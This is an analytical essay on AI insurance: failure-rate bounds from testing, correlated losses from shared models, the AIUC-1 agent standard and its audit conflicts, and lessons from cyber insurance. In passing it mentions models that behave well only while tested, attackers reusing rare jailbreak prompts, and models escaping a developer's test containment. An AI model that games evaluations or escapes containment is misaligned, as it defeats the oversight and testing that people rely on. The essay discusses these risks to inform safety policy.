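After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. That is excellent for a document-sorting tool. But a system that failed at that rate would fail 3,000 times a day if it were used ten million times a day. If each failure could be a disaster, an insurer would want a bound closer to one in a billion, which would take three billion tests without a failure.

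An insurer could instead treat each year as a test. Four years without an AI catastrophe would give an upper bound on the risk of 53% a year, calculated with the full equation because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small n. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high. The bound is useless because four observations contain so little information. The models also change so much from year to year that these are not really repeated trials of the same thing.

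The size of a loss matters as well as its frequency. An error rate counts every failure equally, but extreme losses determine how insurers design liability cover, as *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) points out. A developer could halve its model's error rate by fixing thousands of trivial mistakes without making the worst possible outcome any less likely.

### When real use stops resembling the tests

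All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. But the proof by Singh and colleagues still works if the mix of inputs changes, as long as the insurer knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become. For example, if old batteries are twice as common in a battery model's real use as in its tests, the insurer can give the old batteries in the tests twice the weight.

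The correction fails for inputs that had no chance of appearing in the tests, because there are no test results for them to reweight. It also fails if the right answer for a given input changes, as when criminals find a way to make fraudulent payments look like ordinary ones. Prosiegel lists this second problem, called concept drift, among the risks of insuring AI performance.

A measured error rate is even less reliable for pricing deliberate failures, because attackers look for the inputs that break the system. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model give dangerous instructions. Random testing would probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online. Munich Re suggests estimating the risk of privacy breaches by simulating many attacks and counting how many succeed. This gives a success rate for the attacks the testers thought of, but real attackers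 will drop the ones that fail.

A model that can tell when it is being tested might also behave well in the tests and differently afterwards, and adding more tests of the same kind would not help. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities partly avoid this problem by measuring what a model can do, but they don't produce a frequency that an actuary could use to set a premium.

### A thousand policyholders and one model

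Insurers can tolerate a lot of uncertainty about each customer if the customers' losses are unrelated. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss this year. It expects to pay $10 million, whether or not the losses are related.

If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3.1 million

An insurer with $20 million could pay all its claims in more than 99 years out of 100. If all 1,000 policyholders use the same model, and a single flaw would cause all the losses at once, there is a 99% chance the insurer pays nothing and a 1% chance it owes $1 billion. The standard deviation of its claims is then about $100 million.

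The true correlation is probably somewhere in between, but even a weak one makes losses much less predictable. With a correlation of only 0.01 between any two policyholders' losses, the standard deviation more than triples to $10.4 million. At 0.1, it is about $32 million.

If the insurer's investors want 8% a year, $20 million of capital costs $1,600 per policyholder, and $1 billion costs $80,000. The expected loss is $10,000 per policyholder in both cases. So in the shared-model case, nearly all of the premium pays for a risk that the policyholder can't reduce by being careful. The policyholder could switch to another model or keep a backup, but only the developer can fix the flaw.

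In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Munich Re researchers Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained different kinds of model on the same data and checked whether they made mistakes on the same test cases. Similar kinds of model often did. The researchers also adapted eight language models from several developers to judge whether financial news was good or bad, and found that shared errors were more widespread among these than among their image models. Insuring customers who use different developers' models may therefore diversify an insurer's risk less than it hopes.

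The same researchers adapted various underlying models to several tasks and found that the choice of model tended to raise or lower error rates on many tasks together. The pattern was weaker for sorting news by topic, which had less in common with the other text tasks. These experiments measured everyday errors, using small datasets and, for text, models with at most about 8 billion parameters. The results make it more plausible that a flaw in one model would spread to the products built on it, but an insurer can't use them to estimate how likely 1,000 customers are to suffer a large loss in the same week.

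Insurers can limit their losses through the contract. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that aiSure caps the payout on each guarantee, charges by volume of use and requires regular reports, so Munich Re might spot a cluster of failures early. It also cautions that this does not solve the problem for the whole market. GovAI judged in July 2026 that the risk of many AI claims at once was low or manageable through exclusions, but expected it to grow quickly as businesses came to depend on a few developers. Excluding a catastrophe protects the insurer, but the premium then no longer reflects that risk and so offers no reward for reducing it.

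### Charging for ambiguity

Defenders of AI insurance have a good reply to much of this: insurers have never needed precise probabilities. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. An insurer only needs a price at which it is willing to offer coverage, and it can set that price high when there is little evidence. Weil sees the surcharge as a tax on opacity, because a developer that is hard to evaluate pays more and so has a reason to let outsiders see what it is doing.

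This seems right as an account of how insurance gets started, and it fits the surcharge that Cabantous and colleagues measured. Trout reviewed four kinds of catastrophe and concluded that insurers price risks fairly well once they know what to worry about, even if the probabilities are uncertain, as with nuclear accidents. Insurers did badly with dangers they had not thought of, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. AI catastrophe now looks more like the nuclear case because people have thought about it, though they may have thought about the wrong versions.

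But it is hard to judge a developer's safety from its premium. Suppose experts disagree widely about one developer, and their estimates of its yearly chance of a major loss average 2%. They agree that a second developer's chance is 2.4%. If the insurer raises the first estimate by a quarter to account for the disagreement, to 2.5%, it will charge the first developer more, even though that developer is probably the safer of the two. The first developer can lower its premium by becoming easier to evaluate, without becoming any safer. That would still be useful, because outsiders need to see a danger before they can correct it.

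A high premium can also reflect the cost of capital. Trout expects that insurers willing to cover frontier AI catastrophes at all might charge more than 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. That price would not mean that they expect such a catastrophe every ten years. Trout also notes that insurers sometimes underprice a new risk to win customers and collect claims data before their competitors do, so a low premium may be just as misleading. Comparing one insurer's quotes for two developers would be more informative than either quote alone, if the insurer assessed both developers the same way.

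Better estimates of the possible damage would help. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying an exercise from the US government's terrorism insurance program, in which insurers estimate what they would lose in an imagined attack. Modeled losses from one such attack, on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. A similar exercise for AI could help insurers estimate the size of a loss and might draw attention to dangers they had overlooked, but they would still have to estimate the probability of that loss themselves.

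Weil concedes that the most extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium. Insurers can be judgment-proof too, so they have little reason to charge more for a $10 trillion disaster than for one that just exhausts their capital. But he argues that many precautions should reduce ordinary claims as well as the chance of a catastrophe, including better protection against model theft, stronger containment during testing and closer monitoring of agents. He cites OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, in which containment failed in a way that could also matter in much graver scenarios.

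The overlap is plausible and may be the best argument for expecting ordinary insurance to reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't cover every precaution. A developer that spends six months checking whether its model behaves differently when unobserved might prevent a disaster without preventing any ordinary claims. An insurer that bases its premiums on claims would give the developer no discount for that work.

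## Standards written by insurers and sold with audits and cover

An insurer can reward a precaution without waiting for claims data. It can write a standard, arrange audits, and offer cover to the companies that pass. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup where Trout works, has built its business on this idea. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and it sells certification, testing, and access to insurance. Its best-known customers sell agents to other businesses and want to reassure those businesses' risk managers.

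### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission includes the text of the July 15 release. The standard has 51 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach; keep customers' data apart |
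| Security | 10 | Commission simulated attacks every quarter; block unauthorized actions |
| Safety | 12 | Test before release; block harmful or off-topic output |
| Reliability | 4 | Reduce made-up answers; restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures; keep logs; check the supplier of the underlying model |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or to make weapons of mass destruction |

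Each requirement lists controls, which are specific steps that a company either "should" or "may" take to meet it. To prevent unsafe use of tools, a company should limit its agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log every call. It may also require a person to approve sensitive actions. Limebear counts 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide on the website of the voice AI company ElevenLabs. The requirements also depend on what the agent does, so a voice agent faces some that a text agent doesn't.

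Some of the optional items are precautions an insurer might be expected to require. AIUC describes five whole requirements as optional: flagging high-risk output for human review, monitoring the agent across the company's list of risks, letting users stop or redirect it, running a quality management system, and documenting how the system works. A full record of each chain of actions and tamper-evident logs are also optional ("may") controls, although an insurer would want both in a disputed claim. The flexibility makes sense because a bot that answers questions about apartment listings hardly needs a person to approve every reply. But it also means that two agents with the same certificate can have quite different safeguards, and an insurer that looked only at the certificate would charge the same premium for both.

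Two requirements in the July release are aimed largely at coding agents. Under the first, an agent should detect passwords and access keys in what users type, keep them out of the code it writes and store them securely. Under the second, it should default to safe ways of querying a database, use established login software instead of inventing its own, and check that any software package it recommends exists. Models sometimes make up package names, and an attacker can then publish malware under the invented name. Both requirements come last in their areas, which suggests that AIUC added them recently. A company must promote secure patterns but need not show that the finished code is free of flaws.

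Lovable, which builds software from written instructions, announced its certificate a week after the July release. Gustafsson (2026), in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, says the review covered 75 agent risks and 51 requirements. The coding tool Cursor had added AIUC-1 to the certifications on its security page by late August, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies.

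### Who does the testing

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Limebear. It begins with a search for gaps in the company's safeguards, which the company then fixes. AIUC next attacks the live system with thousands of prompts, looking for leaked data, false answers and unauthorized actions. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence. The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every quarter and a new audit each year. AIUC may revise the standard every quarter.

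AIUC accredits the auditors, who include the British standards body BSI and the accounting firm Sensiba, whose accreditation is provisional. BSI checks governance, policies and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba says an auditor must review the production code, configuration and logs. Limebear says the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC says it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment.

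In these audits, someone outside the company looks at the code, and someone else tries to break the product. This is a real advance on the questionnaires that cyber insurers have often used. The weak point is deciding what to test. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company chooses which of its products to certify and with which tools and data. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he advises buyers to ask which agent, model version and data flows the audit covered, because a vague answer usually means the certificate doesn't apply to what they are buying.

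Agents also change between tests. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a new model, prompt, tool or permission should lead to another review of the affected controls. AIUC-1 itself requires the company to test such a change internally and have a named person approve it. Under that wording, a company could switch to a different model and run it for most of a quarter before AIUC tested the new version.

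### From certificate to policy at ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs (2026) announced on February 11 that it was the first company to have an insurance policy based on AIUC-1 in effect. Its customers use its voice agents for support, sales and scheduling. ElevenLabs says the agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories to earn the certificate, with scenarios modeled on real AI failures. The company says the tests confirmed that its agents were robust but does not say how many they failed.

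TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) summarizes an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. It reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses caused by an agent's false statements, and that traditional insurers back it. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't name those insurers or give the policy's limit or premium. CSIS reports that AIUC offers limits of up to $50 million, but ElevenLabs may have bought much less.

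It is also unclear how far the policy protects the businesses that use ElevenLabs' agents. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform begin up to 75% of the way to certification, so a customer still has to earn its own certificate. Limebear reports that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, earned one in four weeks and that its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. That speed makes certification practical for a small company. It also means that many certified agents will share the same safeguards, so a flaw in ElevenLabs' platform could lead to claims involving all of them.

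The tests give an insurer less information than 5,835 may suggest. Spread evenly, they come to about 417 per category. Even if the agents had passed every test in a category, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on their failure rate at 0.7% for attacks like those. To get from there to a premium, an underwriter needs two more numbers:

expected loss = attacks per year × share that succeed × average loss per success

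With 10,000 attacks a year, a 0.5% success rate and an average loss of $2,000 per successful attack, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The tests can estimate only the success rate. The underwriter would have to guess the number of attacks and the average loss, and tripling either one would change the expected loss more than halving the success rate.

### Whether better results lower the price

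AIUC has said since its launch that the price and availability of its insurance are tied directly to audit results, with better terms for safer systems (Insurance Journal, *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed*, 2025). This is plausible, because the tests produce pass rates for each type of risk, which an underwriter could use to set a price. But AIUC does not appear to have published a rate table, a sample discount or a quote from before and after a company fixed a problem.

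The visible reward for certification is access to cover. Kvist says in ElevenLabs' announcement that insurers are offering AI-specific cover to companies that earn the certificate, and he told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make a company take certain steps to get certified. A pass-or-fail requirement gives a company a strong reason to meet the standard but little reason to exceed it. Companies can also easily avoid the requirement for now, since Armilla, Cowbell and others sell AI cover without requiring AIUC-1.

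For many companies that buy this insurance, the certificate may be worth more than the policy. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, describes corporate purchasing departments as the target of Lovable's announcement. If a certificate helps a company win one large contract, the extra revenue could easily exceed any saving on the premium. That would still reward safer behavior, but the reward would come from the company's customers, who care about leaks and false answers that affect them, rather than from an insurer with an interest in preventing harm to strangers.

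In *AIUC $40m*, Neely (2026) makes the stronger claim that "the premium becomes the audit". This could only be true for people who can see the premium. Comparing published quotes for two certified companies of similar size but with different test results would largely settle whether the claim holds.

### Underwriters Laboratories and crash-test ratings

AIUC's founders compare their plan to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), founded in 1894, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), founded in 1959, both created by American insurers to make products safer. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles startups, repeats the comparison. In its account, early wiring caused fires until building codes and UL listings set minimum standards, and car ownership grew rapidly alongside seat-belt mandates and crash-test ratings.

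The claim about UL is broadly right. Fire insurers in Chicago paid for the laboratory, which the electrical engineer William Merrill started soon after inspecting the wiring at the city's 1893 World's Fair. UL tested products and published lists of those that passed, and local inspectors came to rely on the lists when enforcing electrical codes. UL's share of the credit for the spread of electricity is harder to judge, since power was also getting cheaper and more useful.

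The claim about cars gets the order wrong. Americans owned more than 20 million cars by 1930, but the federal government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968 or publish crash-test ratings until the late 1970s. Three insurance associations originally set up IIHS to support other groups' road-safety work. It turned to its own research at the end of the 1960s and started its current style of crash-test rating in 1995. Its history is good evidence that insurers can pay for useful safety tests, but not that a new technology needs such tests before people will buy it.

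Both bodies earned trust in ways that AIUC could partly copy. UL tested physical samples using published methods, so other laboratories could repeat the tests. Its inspectors also visited factories unannounced to check that the goods being made matched the samples. UL did not sell insurance. Manufacturers' fees eventually replaced the insurers' subsidy, so UL has long taken money from the companies whose products it tests, but this alone did not ruin its reputation.

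IIHS is further removed from the companies it judges. Auto insurers fund it, it buys most of its test cars from dealers, and it publishes bad results as well as good ones. A sister organization collects insurance claims for each car model, and researchers can compare the ratings with deaths and injuries on the road. Drivers of cars with good ratings die less often in comparable crashes, according to the institute's own research.

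AIUC-1's requirements are public, but a company that fails to meet them can keep that private, so outsiders see only the certificates. AIUC also has no public record of claims to compare with its test scores. It could build one over the next few years, and an insurer deciding how much credit to give the certificate would learn more from that record than from more simulated attacks.

### One firm in several roles

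According to Zeltser, AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that the certificates make available. He cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that these roles create a conflict of interest at every step.

AIUC earns more if more companies pass, so it has a reason to keep the standard easy. It also has a reason to require more testing than necessary, because it conducts the technical tests for certification itself. Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing at least once a quarter, which creates steady demand for that service. Auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies seeking certification choose them. Zeltser notes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already hurt the credibility of SOC 2, the most common report on how a software supplier protects data.

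Some of the companies that AIUC certifies also help write the rules. According to Limebear, ElevenLabs is a technical contributor on the requirements for voice agents, and it presumably knows more than most about how voice agents fail. Sensiba reports that the nonprofit MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance, a Stanford laboratory and more than 250 corporate security leaders are also involved. Many of those security leaders work for companies that buy agents, which have an interest in a demanding standard.

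TBPN Digest says AIUC modeled its standard partly on Moody's credit ratings. Zeltser uses credit ratings as a warning, because bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that overrated a bond still collected its fee and did not have to repay investors. AIUC's founders reply that their position is different because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies.

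### Who pays if the standard is lax

The founders' reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC keeps. Its policies rely on other insurers' money, including underwriting at Lloyd's for Lovable's policy, as Stan reports. AIUC does not appear to have disclosed its share.

That share is probably small, judging by AIUC's size. It raised $15 million in 2025 from backers including Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For* names Cosmos Ventures as another AIUC investor. In September 2026, Neely put the amount raised at $40 million, citing an interview with Kvist, but did not specify whether this was a new round or a total. Even if AIUC still had all $40 million, it could not pay one claim at the $50 million limit.

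A hypothetical example shows how this changes the incentive. Suppose a company would fail a strict standard but pass a lax one. The company pays a premium of $100,000, and its expected claims are $130,000. AIUC makes $50,000 from certification and testing, after costs, and takes a 15% commission on the premium.

| Share of claims AIUC pays | AIUC's expected result | Other insurers' expected result |
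|---|---|---|
| None | +$65,000 | −$45,000 |
| 10% | +$52,000 | −$32,000 |
| 50% | $0 | +$20,000 |

AIUC would profit from this customer as long as it paid less than half of all claims. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any intermediary that earns fees up front and passes on most of the losses.

The other insurers would not tolerate this forever. They can inspect AIUC's work, make its commission depend on claims, or withdraw their money, which would leave it with little to sell. This threat probably disciplines AIUC more than its own share of the losses does. It works well for frequent claims, such as those over wrong refunds issued by agents, because a lax standard would show up in the results within a year or two. But it works poorly for rare, severe losses, because AIUC could certify badly defended agents for years, collect its fees, and look no worse than a careful competitor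 until the first disaster. Even an insurer that paid every claim itself would have little reason to care about harm above the policy's limit.

The founders' argument would be more convincing if AIUC published the share of losses it keeps, tied its commission to claims, or let a separate firm do the testing. Some proposals go further and would have the government license the firms that verify safety. To its credit, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance firms or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". That warning also applies to AIUC-1, because if many insurers came to accept its certificate, they would all overlook any risk its tests missed.

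### What reaches frontier developers

Kvist, who was Anthropic's first product hire, told the Cosmos Institute that his work is "underwriting frontier AI systems". AIUC-1 is narrower than that. It applies to an identified agent in use, and most of its requirements concern what that agent does to customers and their data.

The frontier developer appears in the standard mainly as a supplier. A company seeking certification must check how the maker of its underlying model handles data, privacy, security and compliance. The two requirements on society, which cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, go a little further. Their main control requires the developer's own test results on dangerous capabilities and on the measures against them, but sets no pass mark. The company could presumably meet this control with the safety report that the developer publishes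 alongside a new model, so its certificate would depend on the developer's own account. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at this area because documents alone can satisfy it.

If thousands of deployers needed those results, a developer that stopped publishing them would lose business. This pressure is useful but weak, because the leading developers already publish such reports for most major releases, and a deployer gets the same credit whether the results are reassuring or alarming.

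Some of the greatest dangers arise before any deployer is involved. AIUC-1 does not require anyone to protect a model from theft during training, check whether it behaves differently when unobserved, or delay a training run after a worrying result. A certificate for one of OpenAI's commercial agents would not have covered the test environment that the company's models escaped before the Hugging Face break-in.

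Parts of AIUC-1 would also apply to AI that developers use internally. Developers now rely on agents to write code and run experiments, and these agents need limits on the systems they can reach, alerts when they exceed those limits, and logs that investigators can trust. AIUC-1 describes all three, although it makes sandboxing and tamper-evident logs optional. Since the applicant chooses which agent to certify, a developer could submit its internal agents, but it would have little commercial reason to do so because no customer is asking for the certificate.

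AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment is under control. Likewise, thousands of clean tests on a voice agent provide almost no evidence of how its developer trains the next model. AIUC recommends separate scrutiny of model providers, with consistent disclosures, notice of changes, and audits whose cost several customers share. This scrutiny could give insurers a basis for rewarding frontier developers, but AIUC-1 does not provide it.

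## What cyber insurers' security requirements achieved

Cyber insurance began with a reward much like the one AIUC advertises. In 1997, the insurer AIG backed a new policy for companies doing business online. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, and a company with a certificate from the National Computer Security Association got 25% off, according to getAbstract's summary of a book by the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff. Insurers have since had almost thirty years to find out whether such rewards make customers more secure. Their record is probably the closest test of the plans for AI, because they also had to price the risks of a fast-changing technology when they had few past claims to go on and many of their customers used the same software.

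### Early questionnaires

The cyber insurance market grew after California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been breached. Customers could then sue, and companies wanted insurance for the legal bills (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*). By 2012, US officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. The Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable that October on how to help the market grow.

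In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues examined more than 180 sets of filings that insurers had made with state regulators between 2007 and 2017, including 44 application questionnaires. The questions covered technology, staff policies, legal compliance and past incidents. The researchers found them mostly reasonable, though Romanosky noted gaps, especially about the security of an applicant's suppliers.

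The answers often had little or no effect on the price. The simplest policies charged every customer the same. One insurer estimated a 0.20% yearly chance of a computer attack and an average cost of $49,800. That gives an expected loss of $99.60, and the insurer charged $153. Other insurers started with a base rate for the company's size and multiplied it by a factor for the industry, such as 0.85 for accountants and 1.20 for health care.

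Only the more elaborate premium formulas used applicants' answers to security questions. One California filing included questions about whether the applicant had a written security policy and whether it reviewed that policy every year. An applicant that answered yes to both got a multiplier of 0.80 to 0.90, while one that answered no to both got 1.10 to 1.20. On a $5,000 base premium, the gap could reach $2,000. But a company could answer yes to both without anyone following the policy.

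Insurers admitted how little they knew. One told its regulator that it had developed its rates by "analyzing the rates of the main competitors", and the researchers took this to mean that it was using someone else's guess. Romanosky (2022), in *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, told a government advisory council that insurers did not know which controls reduced risk the most.

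### Ransomware and the minimum controls

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them, forced insurers to ask more of their customers. Claims surged in 2019 and 2020, just as more companies were buying cover. The US government's audit office reported that the share of one large broker's clients with cyber insurance rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020 (GAO 2021). Some insurers paid out more in claims than they collected in premiums, according to *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation* (2025), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD.

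Insurers raised prices and cut limits. GAO cites a survey in which more than half of brokers' clients saw increases of 10% to 30% in late 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. US cyber premiums, excluding policies from lightly regulated "surplus lines" insurers, were $4.6 billion in 2021, more than twice the 2019 total, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023).

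Insurers also began refusing customers who lacked basic protections. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by the broker Marsh McLennan, lists 12 controls that had become minimum requirements. They include multi-factor authentication (MFA), which makes users prove their identity in a second way besides a password, and endpoint detection and response (EDR), which monitors laptops and servers for signs of an attack. Companies also needed tested, encrypted backups so that they could restore their files without paying a ransom. A company that fell short on any of the 12 risked being denied cover, which is a much stronger incentive than a multiplier of 0.80.

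The underwriters who rewrote these rules relied largely on judgment. Slides published by NAIC (2024), the association of US state insurance regulators, quote one who overhauled a ransomware model "from my understanding and not from real data". Their judgment was reasonable, since stolen passwords are a common way into a network and a company with working backups has less reason to pay a ransom.

### Whether the controls reduced claims

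Marsh McLennan tested the controls by matching companies' answers to its own security questionnaire with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it calculated

ratio = chance of an incident without the control ÷ chance of an incident with it

A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
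|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on each computer | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security, an early form of EDR | 2.23 | 82% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

These ratios probably overstate the effect of some controls. Fixing critical flaws quickly should matter more than fixing the less serious "high-severity" ones, but it has a lower ratio, likely because the few companies that fix high-severity flaws within a week are also well run in other ways. The hardening figure compares nearly all companies with the 4% that lacked the control, which may have had many other problems. Marsh McLennan examined each control separately and warns against multiplying the ratios together.

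The results for MFA depended on how widely a company used it. Companies that required it for administrators' accounts had slightly more incidents than companies that didn't, a ratio of 0.85. Companies that required it for administrators, all remote logins and their most sensitive data had about 31% fewer incidents, a ratio of 1.44. An insurer that asks only whether a company uses MFA would miss this difference.

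Later results are similar but more modest. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that companies rehearsing their response to a breach are 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. Each 25-percentage-point increase in the share of computers with EDR was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach, and phishing-resistant MFA with a 9% lower chance than ordinary MFA. Research pooling many such studies also finds that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one.

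Daniel Woods, a security researcher at the insurer Coalition, and his colleague Sezaneh Seymour presented a review of this kind to state regulators in May 2024. According to minutes published by NAIC (2024), Seymour said that Coalition's customers made 64% fewer claims than the market average. Coalition warns customers about weaknesses during the policy, as part of an approach it calls "active insurance". But it also chooses whom to insure, so some of the gap may come from selecting safer customers.

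None of these figures separates companies that adopted a control because an insurer pushed them from those that would have adopted it anyway. Surveys offer some evidence. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites one by the security company Delinea in which 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In another, by Sophos, 76% had invested in their defenses to apply for insurance. Both firms sell security products, and companies may not properly use the products they buy. Still, the requirements probably had some effect on what companies bought. FDD reports that security chiefs use insurers' demands to win arguments with their boards, so a requirement could plausibly matter even when the discount is small.

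### Whether safer companies paid less

The best evidence on price comes from Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, whose work Pain and Romanosky include in their report. Ning studied policies sold between 2019 and 2022, using data from one of the largest US insurance brokers. The data included security scores from outside firms, which scan a company's systems over the internet for open ports, known flaws and signs of infection.

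The outside security scores had no meaningful effect on premiums and did not predict who got cover. To decide whom to insure, insurers relied on applicants' own answers to a questionnaire, so a company that reported good security had a better chance of getting cover. Insurers mostly controlled their risk by limiting how much cover they sold, especially to large companies.

Ning also looked for moral hazard and found none. After companies bought cyber insurance, their scores did not worsen and they did not have more incidents, which suggests that insurance did not make them careless. However, the questionnaire findings cover only 2021 and 2022, when insurers were at their most cautious, and many insurers could not get the outside scores at all.

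Insurers may have had a good reason to ignore the scores when setting prices. Taylor Fry's *Effective cyber hygiene* describes a study in which Gallagher Re found that outside scans were best at picking out the worst 20% of risks, but that revenue and industry better predicted how often companies made claims. An insurer could therefore use scans to turn away the worst applicants and charge the rest according to their size. But a company that passed the scan would then have little reason to improve further.

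Premium savings are often too small to motivate companies to improve their security. Pain and Romanosky point out that saving $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit won't persuade a company to spend $100,000 on security.

### Whether the requirements survived falling prices

Insurers can be strict when cover is scarce, because customers have few alternatives. Cover became less scarce in 2023. Global premiums had risen from about $6.5 billion to $13.9 billion over 2021 and 2022, but FDD reports that they grew by less than 4% the next year. Prices then fell by double digits in 2023/24, according to the broker Howden in Claims Journal's *Cyber Insurance Rates Fall As Businesses Improve Security, Report Says* (2024). Howden credited better security, including MFA, and insurers' eagerness to sell more. Meanwhile, recorded ransomware incidents rose 18% in the first five months of 2024.

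Insurers seem to have kept requiring minimum controls after prices fell. Marsh McLennan was still tracking the same 12 controls in August 2025, and Pain and Romanosky wrote in March 2026 that insurers often require minimum standards before offering cover. FDD doubts that underwriting will return to its 2015 standards, because insurers now have claims data on ransomware. But insurers rarely publish how many applicants they refuse, so it is hard to tell whether they enforce the requirements as strictly as they did in 2021.

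Cyber insurance has done less to raise security above the required minimum. Pain and Romanosky find that insurers still struggle to distinguish customers by risk and that their terms don't always give companies with the weakest security a strong incentive to improve. Many insurers offer free security services, but in one survey nearly a third of respondents didn't know that their policy included any. Other customers worry that what they reveal will raise their premiums.

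Some insurers now reward customers who allow closer checks of their security. FDD mentions one that gives a discount to customers who let it assess their cloud systems. The Swiss insurer Helvetia says customers who invite outside hackers to keep looking for flaws may get better terms. These offers address the main weakness of the questionnaires, but they are still exceptions.

### Travelers and a wrong answer about MFA

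International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy in early 2022. Hackers had attacked ICS once before, in December 2020, using an administrator's username and password. ICS disclosed the attack and said it had since improved its security. On the application, ICS answered yes to a question about whether it required multi-factor authentication (MFA) "for administrative or privileged access", according to *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, an analysis by the law firm Taft.

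The policy, which had a $1 million limit, began on April 4. In May, ICS suffered another ransomware attack. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS used MFA only on its firewall, not on the server the attackers had hit. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that the insurer asked a federal court in July to rescind the policy, or treat it as if it had never existed. Travelers said it would not have sold the policy had it known the truth. On August 26, the two sides agreed that the policy was void from the start and that ICS had no cover for any claim, past or future (Insurance Journal, 2022).

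No court had to decide whether the answer was false. Taft thought Travelers might have struggled at trial, and the question Taft quotes does not mention servers. Reed Smith (2022), another law firm, notes that Travelers also accused ICS of claiming elsewhere in its application to use MFA for email, remote access and servers. The question Taft quotes is nearly the same as the one that had a ratio of 0.85 in Marsh McLennan's study, so Travelers would have learned very little from a truthful yes.

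Rescission saved Travelers from paying the claim, but it came too late to prevent the attack. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations* concludes that failing to check an applicant's answers is costly for both sides. With liability insurance, the people the customer has harmed can also lose money, because they may be left with a claim against a bankrupt company.

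The threat of rescission might still make other applicants more careful, but insurers seldom follow through. FDD says they have not used the claims process to hold customers to their promises, perhaps because they fear losing business or losing in court. The threat also does not prevent honest mistakes, since an executive who knows that the company has bought MFA may not know which systems lack it.

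Wrong answers also make it harder for insurers to learn what works. Suppose that 2% of companies with full MFA have an incident each year, compared with 2.88% of companies without it, which matches Marsh McLennan's ratio of 1.44. If three in ten companies that answer yes don't really have it, the group that answers yes will have an incident rate of

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 2.88% ≈ 2.26%

The insurer would conclude that MFA reduces incidents by 21%, when the true figure is 31%. It would then offer too small a discount, and the honest companies would pay for the others' claims.

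### The case that AI insurance will do worse

Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Wolff argue from this history that cyber insurance helps companies pay for incidents and avoid liability but "does little to actually strengthen their cybersecurity". They expect the same of AI insurance.

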